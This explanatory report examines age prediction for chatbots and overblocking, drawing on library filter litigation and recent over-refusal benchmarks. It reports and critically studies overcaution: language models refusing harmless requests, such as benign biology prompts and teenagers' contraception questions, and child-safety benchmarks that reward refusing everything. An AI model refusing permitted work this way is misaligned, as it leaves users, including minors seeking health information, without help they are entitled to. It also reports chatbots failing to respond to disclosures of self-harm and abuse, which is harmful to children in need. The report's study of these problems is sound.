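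OpenAI limits some of the risk by not receiving the selfie or document and by not letting parents linked to a teenager's account read the conversations. But Persona's seven-day deadline does not cover the date of birth or age estimate that OpenAI receives and stores. Adults can email an objection to the use of their data for age prediction. Otherwise, adults who don't want their behavior profiled have to verify their age by submitting a selfie or a document. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that asking for identification in some cases was "a privacy compromise for adults" but called it "a worthy tradeoff", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

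### A flag on the child's device

Ambrose proposes that Congress require phones and computers to offer a "child flag", which parents could switch on once, when they set up a child's device. Apps and websites with age-restricted material would have to check for the flag and block that material if the flag is on. Chatbot companies would need no documents, selfies or behavioral scores. A chatbot could also respond to the flag by switching to milder settings rather than blocking anything.

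The flag misclassifies very few adults as minors, mainly those who borrow a child's tablet. A device without a flag counts as an adult's, so the flag does nothing for children whose parents never set it. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* cites a report by the Family Online Safety Institute in which about 47% of parents made full use of the controls on their children's smartphones. If half of the parents in the worked example set the flag, 4 million minors would still count as adults, ten times as many as under the system that is right 95% of the time. A law could make the flag the default on devices sold for children, but many teenagers have an ordinary phone or a parent's old one.

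### Proving an age without a name

Privacy-preserving proofs are meant to be as reliable as an identity document while disclosing less. A government office or a bank that already knows a person's birthdate issues a digital credential, which the person keeps on a phone. When a chatbot company asks for proof of age, the phone can send a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that lets the company confirm the owner is over 18 without learning their name or birthdate. A simpler version is a single-use token that contains only the statement "over 18". European data protection law favors designs like these over central databases of identity documents, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, and the Australians surveyed were far more comfortable with single-use tokens than with activity tracking.

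These proofs do more for privacy than for access. Somebody has to check a document or record before issuing the credential, so an adult without papers is no better off. An 18-year-old can also unlock a phone for a younger friend, which is hard to detect when the system reveals nothing about the user. The proof works well for the explicit story, since the 35-year-old could supply it with the request.

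### Is inference lighter than a document check?

In the worked example, a universal document check would interrupt all 92 million adults, while inference at 95% accuracy would interrupt 4.6 million. Where Persona accepts a selfie, adults without a passport or driver's license can appeal too. By these measures, inference burdens adults much less. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court regarded even a compulsory identity check as an incidental burden on adults. If a court takes the same view, inference might seem to need little further defense.

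But *Paxton* concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors, and according to the FTC's workshop slides, it is unsettled how courts will weigh privacy against child protection in other cases. Inference also burdens users differently, because a shop assistant looks at a customer's license once, while an age-prediction system keeps analyzing the user's behavior. The system needs the kind of record that worried Justice Kagan in *Paxton*.

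Age inference also burdens some adults more than others. The adults most likely to be mistaken for minors are presumably those whose chatbot use resembles a minor's, such as a 19-year-old student, a teacher who plans lessons with the chatbot or a parent who shares an account with a child. They must either accept a stricter chatbot or appeal. Those who appeal still have to go through a document or face check, so inference only delays it.

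When OpenAI moves a user's account to the teenage settings, it emails the user and shows the age category in the account settings. An adult whose account starts with those settings may never think to check, and may assume that ChatGPT refuses certain things to everyone. It is even harder to learn how many adults are misclassified, because a company that voluntarily infers users' ages does not have to disclose the number. A state that requires documents, by contrast, has to defend the burden on adults if somebody sues.

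Inferring age is easiest to defend when it triggers mild settings that adults would hardly notice and can quickly reverse. It is a weaker basis for withholding something an adult badly wants or needs, because the adult then has to give up privacy to correct the company's mistake. If the company published its error rates for minors and adults, and explained how it counts uncertain cases, outsiders could judge the tradeoff. The number of appeals would be a poor substitute because it leaves out adults who gave up or never knew about the error.

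## How much lawful material do rules for minors block by mistake?

Even if a chatbot company knew every user's age, its software would sometimes mistake a 15-year-old's question about contraception for a request for sexual content. This error is called overblocking, which means blocking material that the user has a right to and that nobody meant the rule to cover. Underblocking is the opposite error, letting through material that the rule should have stopped. American judges had to weigh the two against each other more than twenty years ago, when Congress pushed public libraries to filter the internet.

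### Filters in public libraries

The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 required public libraries that used federal money for internet access to install software that blocked obscene images and child pornography for everyone, and also blocked images harmful to minors when a minor was using the computer. The act covered only images, but the filters of the time sorted pages mainly by their words.

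Libraries, library users and website publishers sued. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania said the software inherently trades off overblocking against underblocking. It found that filters had wrongly blocked pages about churches, politics, health, careers, sports and travel, and it struck down the condition.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), but no opinion had a majority. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, reasoned that librarians have always chosen what to put on their shelves and that most leave out pornography. He saw little reason to judge the same choice more harshly for websites. He accepted that filters made mistakes, but said a user could ask a librarian to unblock the page, and an adult could have the whole filter turned off. The government's lawyer had assured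 the Court that adults would not need to give a reason.

Justices Kennedy and Breyer cast the other two votes, and both relied on that assurance. Kennedy wrote that there was "little to this case" if a librarian would unblock material for an adult without significant delay. He added that if some libraries could not do so, their users could bring an as-applied challenge. Breyer asked whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to the law's benefits, a test stricter than rational basis review but looser than strict scrutiny. He found that no one had shown a clearly better tool than filters. He also thought that asking a librarian to unblock a page was no more burdensome than requesting a book from closed stacks or waiting for an interlibrary loan.

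Justice Stevens, dissenting, replied that people who don't know what a filter hides have no reason to ask for it. He compared the law to keeping much of a library's collection in unmarked, locked rooms. Justice David Souter, joined by Justice Ginsburg, doubted that unblocking would be so easy. The statute allowed librarians to turn off the filter for research or other lawful purposes but did not require them to, and the trial court had said unblocking could take days. Filter companies also kept their lists secret, so libraries did not know what their filters were blocking.

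Stevens's objection is hard to answer, because the right to ask helps only people who notice that something is missing. The justices also paid little attention to what minors lost. Under one of the two funding programs, librarians could turn off the filter only for adults. Souter would have upheld the law if only children's interests had been at stake, and he thought the awkwardness of asking was too slight to matter. But a 15-year-old might find it hard to ask a librarian for a page about contraception. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has since recognized minors' own rights to receive speech online.

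The decision concerned a condition on public money, so it doesn't establish that Congress could order a private company to filter its chatbot. But Kennedy's and Breyer's votes depended on how quickly an adult could get past a mistaken block. A librarian can usually see that the person asking is an adult, but an adult whom ChatGPT treats as a minor has to submit a selfie or a document.

### The price of a stricter setting

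While the library case was pending, Caroline Richardson and colleagues published a study in the medical journal *JAMA* that measured both kinds of error. They tested six filters at three levels of strictness and searched for 24 health topics, including birth control, according to California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds*.

| Filter setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
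|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

In a study from the health foundation KFF, web filters on their strictest setting blocked four more pornographic sites in every hundred than on their mildest, and about 17 times as many health sites. KFF's summary, *See No Evil* (2002), concluded that filters could block pornography without much harm to health research, but only if libraries and schools avoided the strictest settings.

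Filters also blocked some topics more than the averages suggest. Even at the mildest setting, they blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up in some searches on homosexuality and on sexual topics such as condoms. The Advocate (2002) reported that the blocked pages included one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on sexually transmitted diseases and one from the Food and Drug Administration on birth control. It also cited a 2001 survey in which 44% of 15- to 17-year-olds had used the internet to research subjects like these. Many of them would have had a filter at school, since 73% of schools already used one, according to PBS (2002).

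The Child Online Protection Act returned to the trial court for newer evidence, and Judge Lowell Reed struck it down in 2007 after a month-long trial. He found that all but the worst filters protected children far better than the law would, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Law shielding kids from porn sites is struck*.

Reed found that filters generally caught about 95% of sexually explicit material. Estimates of overblocking varied much more, and one study found rates between about 5% and 11% for three products. A government expert reported that AOL's filter blocked 98.7% of the explicit pages that popular searches returned, but also 19.6% of the other pages. Reed did not trust the 19.6% figure, because AOL's setting for older teenagers also blocked violent material, so some of the pages counted as mistakes were ones the filter was meant to block. To measure overblocking meaningfully,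 a tester has to know exactly what the rule was supposed to cover.

He considered underblocking the more serious error, partly because a parent could add a wrongly blocked site to an approved list. That is a reasonable argument for a family computer, but it works less well for a chatbot, which writes a new answer each time and has no fixed pages to approve. It also requires the 15-year-old to tell a parent about the question, and some teenagers ask a chatbot because they don't want to tell a parent.

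### Why a language model refuses harmless requests

By 2007 some filters could use context to block "breast" next to "sexy" but allow it next to "chicken" or "cancer". Language models understand context far better than those filters did, yet they have made similar mistakes. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. A model trained to refuse violent requests may react to the word "kill" and misunderstand the question. Making the model stricter about real threats can make this problem worse.

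Researchers usually call the problem over-refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes the two best-known tests for it. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts, and the XSTest paper attributes many wrongful refusals to models relying too heavily on particular words. OR-Bench, a later test, has 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are not.

Whole topics can cause the same problem as single words. If a company trains a model to be careful about sexual topics with minors, questions about contraception, puberty or being gay will resemble requests the model should refuse. The model can't classify these requests with certainty, so the company has to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate.

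The threshold formula for age prediction applies here too. If the company thinks answering a forbidden request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, it should refuse any request with more than a 10% chance of being forbidden. About nine in ten requests just above that threshold are harmless.

Legal risk lowers the threshold for refusal further. If a possible lawsuit makes a wrong answer 99 times as costly to the company as a wrong refusal, the company refuses any request with more than a 1% chance of being forbidden. Near that threshold, it refuses about 99 harmless requests for each forbidden one. A teenager refused an answer about contraception, for example, is unlikely to sue. The Los Angeles bookseller in the 1959 case faced the same imbalance. So did web publishers, who risked criminal prosecution under the 1998 act, as Reed noted in a passage quoted by the ACLU.

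### How often current models refuse wrongly

Recent models do well on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 5,914 harmless prompts from such tests. The classic sets were close to saturated, meaning they no longer reveal many mistakes.

Wrongful refusals have been common on subjects that worry AI companies more. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes 12 biology prompts that it classes as benign. Claude Opus 4.7 refused them in 91.7% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. The test is small, and Anthropic has released newer models since. But the gap between these results and those of the classic tests suggests that a model with a low overall rate of wrongful refusals can still have a very high rate on a single sensitive subject. The same could be true of material about minors and sex.

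The instructions around a request also affect refusals. Under one framing in the same benchmark, Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate across all the biology prompts, benign or not, rose from 0.6% to 86.7%. Explaining a request may not help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* reports that small models refused more when told they were working in a legal setting, and it cites a cybersecurity study in which stating that a user had authorization also increased refusals. A 15-year-old who adds that a question is for health class might be no more likely to get an answer, though neither study tested that.

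Speech may cause more errors than text. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that accept audio, Gemini 2.5 refused an average of 66.2% of requests that only seemed harmful, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8%. All the models refused less often when they also received a written description of the background, which young children who speak to a chatbot seldom supply.

### Benchmarks that reward refusal

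Tests of child safety mostly measure whether models let harmful material through, rather than whether they block lawful material by mistake. *MinorBench* (2025) tested six models on 299 prompts and treated a higher refusal rate as better, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. Jiao and Afroogh (2025), in *Safe-Child-LLM*, used 200 prompts designed to provoke bad answers and graded how well models refused them. *CAREBench* (2026) gives credit both for refusing and for steering a conversation somewhere safer, but it too tests only whether models are too permissive.

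Some of the prompts are also questions a minor could reasonably ask. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites one from *MinorBench* about what happens if somebody drinks too much alcohol at a party. A teacher might not want a classroom chatbot to discuss it, but a 15-year-old on the way to a party has good reason to know.

Two other projects come closer to measuring both errors. *LLM Safety for Children* (2025) reports both harmful answers and refusals for six models. The Llama models gave fewer harmful answers than most and refused more often, but the test does not separate wrongful refusals from justified ones. *CR4T* (2026) describes a system that rewrites unsuitable answers for teenagers. Its developers also ran it on 1,790 safe exchanges to see whether it changed them needlessly, which is the right kind of check but covers rewriting rather than refusal.

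Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, including some harmless ones as a control. They asked 13 models 500 of these questions without indicating that a child was asking. About a quarter of all responses, and 83.8% of those on self-harm, refused without offering any guidance. These figures include refusals that may have been right in substance but didn't suggest where else the child could get help, so they are not a wrongful-refusal rate. An AI model graded the responses, and it was stricter than the other graders the researchers had considered.

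The most important figure here is how often a chatbot on teenage settings refuses a lawful question that its own rules allow. None of these benchmarks reports it, either overall or for questions about contraception or being gay. The *JAMA* study suggests which topics to test, but it examined web filters from 2002. Chatbot refusal rates could also serve as evidence in a European case like *Macatė*.

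### When the user needs help

With self-harm and abuse, the problem is often a poor response to someone who needed a good one. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, using scenarios written by clinicians. They tested each chatbot with and without an instruction, based on OpenAI's Under-18 Principles, that said the user was 13 to 17 and described how the chatbot should behave.

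The instruction cut failures on the clinicians' criteria from 43.3% to 24.9%. It worked best against behavior that it named. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, although many of the improved replies only partly met the standard. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, and failures to respond to self-harm stayed near 75%. The teenagers were simulated and an AI model scored the conversations, so the exact rates should be read with some caution. The test does not count refusals of harmless questions, so it cannot show whether the instruction caused more overblocking.

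Abuse has received even less attention. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined 17 sets of safety categories that companies and researchers use and found no category for a child who reveals that someone is hurting them. The sets covered abuse as something a chatbot must not depict or encourage, so a filter built on them could treat a child's report as forbidden content.

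They also sent five invented messages to six chatbots. In one, a child asking for homework help mentions being hurt at home. None of the 30 replies to the five messages asked the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. But all six chatbots recognized the harm when a child said that a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret. Thirty replies are too few for reliable rates, but the contrast suggests that chatbots notice abuse more readily when the message resembles a request they should refuse.

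### Adding up the mistakes

Wrongful refusals to minors are only part of the total. Adults whom the system treats as minors also lose everything that the teenage settings withhold and the adult settings would have allowed. For them, even a refusal that follows the rules perfectly is a mistake. The total is:

overblocked requests = *T* × *n* × *w* + *F* × *n* × (*w* + *d*)

Here *T* is the number of minors whom the system treats as minors, *F* is the number of false minors, and *n* is the number of requests each user sends in a week. *w* is the share of requests that the teenage settings refuse by mistake, and *d* is the share that they refuse on purpose but that an adult could have had.

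In the earlier example, a system with 100 million users classified 95% of minors and 95% of adults correctly, which put 7.6 million minors and 4.6 million adults mistaken for minors on teenage settings. Suppose that each user sends 100 requests a week, and that the teenage settings refuse one request in 1,000 by mistake and another four in 1,000 on purpose. These rates are invented because no company publishes real ones in this form. The table shows the weekly result and how it would change.

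| Scenario | Refused to minors by mistake | Refused to false minors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 760,000 | 2.3 million | 3.06 million |
| Half as many mistaken refusals | 380,000 | 2.07 million | 2.45 million |
| Careful answers to half of what the rules now refuse on purpose | 760,000 | 1.38 million | 2.14 million |
| Appeals that quickly restore half of the false minors | 760,000 | 1.15 million | 1.91 million |
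| An age threshold that catches 99% of minors but clears only 85% of adults | 792,000 | 6.9 million | 7.69 million |

On these assumptions, three-quarters of the overblocking affects adults, and the age threshold matters more than any other factor in the table. This share depends on who uses the service. On a homework site with the same number of users, half of them minors, the same rates would produce 4.75 million mistaken refusals to minors and 1.25 million to adults.

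The sum counts all refusals equally, though some do more harm than others. A 35-year-old who can't get an explicit story loses less than a 15-year-old who can't find out how emergency contraception works. A company could weight each kind of refusal by its estimated harm, and minors' share of the total would probably rise. The sum also leaves out questions that people stop asking after a refusal, and refusals that correctly follow a rule for minors that is too broad. If the rules forbid a 17-year-old to role-play a sword fight, the sum doesn't count that refusal as a mistake, even if it is hard to justify.

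### Careful answers instead of refusals

Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with young people in difficult situations, and showed them chatbots' replies to invented messages about problems such as abuse, bullying and eating disorders. Several practitioners thought a bare refusal could do harm. One said it could teach a lonely child that "you can never reach out for any type of support".

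The same practitioners did not want chatbots to answer everything. They were alarmed by replies that gave the locations of high bridges to a user who had just failed a test and that listed dangerous doses of medicine. They preferred responses that left out the dangerous detail, asked what was going on and directed the child to a person who could help. *CR4T* handles self-harm similarly, removing methods and doses while acknowledging the user's distress and encouraging them to seek support.

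The tone of a refusal matters even when refusing is right. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models' refusals of requests about self-harm were more sympathetic than their other refusals. It still recommends making them less judgmental, because people who think about hurting themselves may already feel ashamed.

Careful answers are harder to get right than refusals. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that some chatbots produced before replying. When the reasoning mentioned a risk but didn't include a plan for everything the situation required, 58% of the replies failed, only slightly better than the 66% that failed when it didn't mention the risk at all. When it included a plan for every required step, 14% failed. A general instruction to be kind to teenagers is therefore unlikely to be enough, and companies would have to specify what a good reply contains.

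Referring the child to an adult can also be the wrong response. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that models scored higher on the KORA benchmark the more often they suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult. But Arif and colleagues examined 65 responses to children whose parent or relative might be hurting them, and found that about a quarter recommended a parent or family member without qualification. Fewer than a third clearly suggested someone outside the situation.

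### Age bands, appeals and published figures

Finer age bands would block less lawful material by mistake than one rule for everyone under 18. A 7-year-old and a 17-year-old need different answers to "How are babies made?" AOL's filter offered four age settings nearly twenty years ago. But age prediction is too rough for narrow bands and would put many users in the wrong one. One practitioner suggested that, for some questions, the chatbot could say what applies at each age and let the user pick out the relevant part. It could then answer a question about clinic rules or consent laws without knowing the user's age.

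A quick appeal helps adults mistaken for minors the most. To meet the condition that Kennedy and Breyer set for libraries, the appeal would have to work without significant delay, and the chatbot would have to tell users when a refusal came from the teenage settings. Otherwise users face the problem Stevens raised about library filters, that people may not know there is anything to appeal. Some users will not appeal if it means giving up their privacy. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, one user described leaving a platform after it asked for a face check, for fear of being hacked or identified. If teenagers could also ask for a review of a refusal, a second model could carry it out within seconds. Even that is too slow for someone in crisis, so the chatbot's first reply has to be good.

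Published error rates would make the other remedies easier to judge. Souter complained in 2003 that libraries could not see what their filters blocked, and chatbot users have much the same problem. Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymized data on how children use their products. The companies could also ask their chatbots the same lawful questions on adult and teenage settings, then publish the refusals by subject alongside the rate at which forbidden requests get through. Both figures are needed because a company could lower the second by refusing more requests, including lawful ones.
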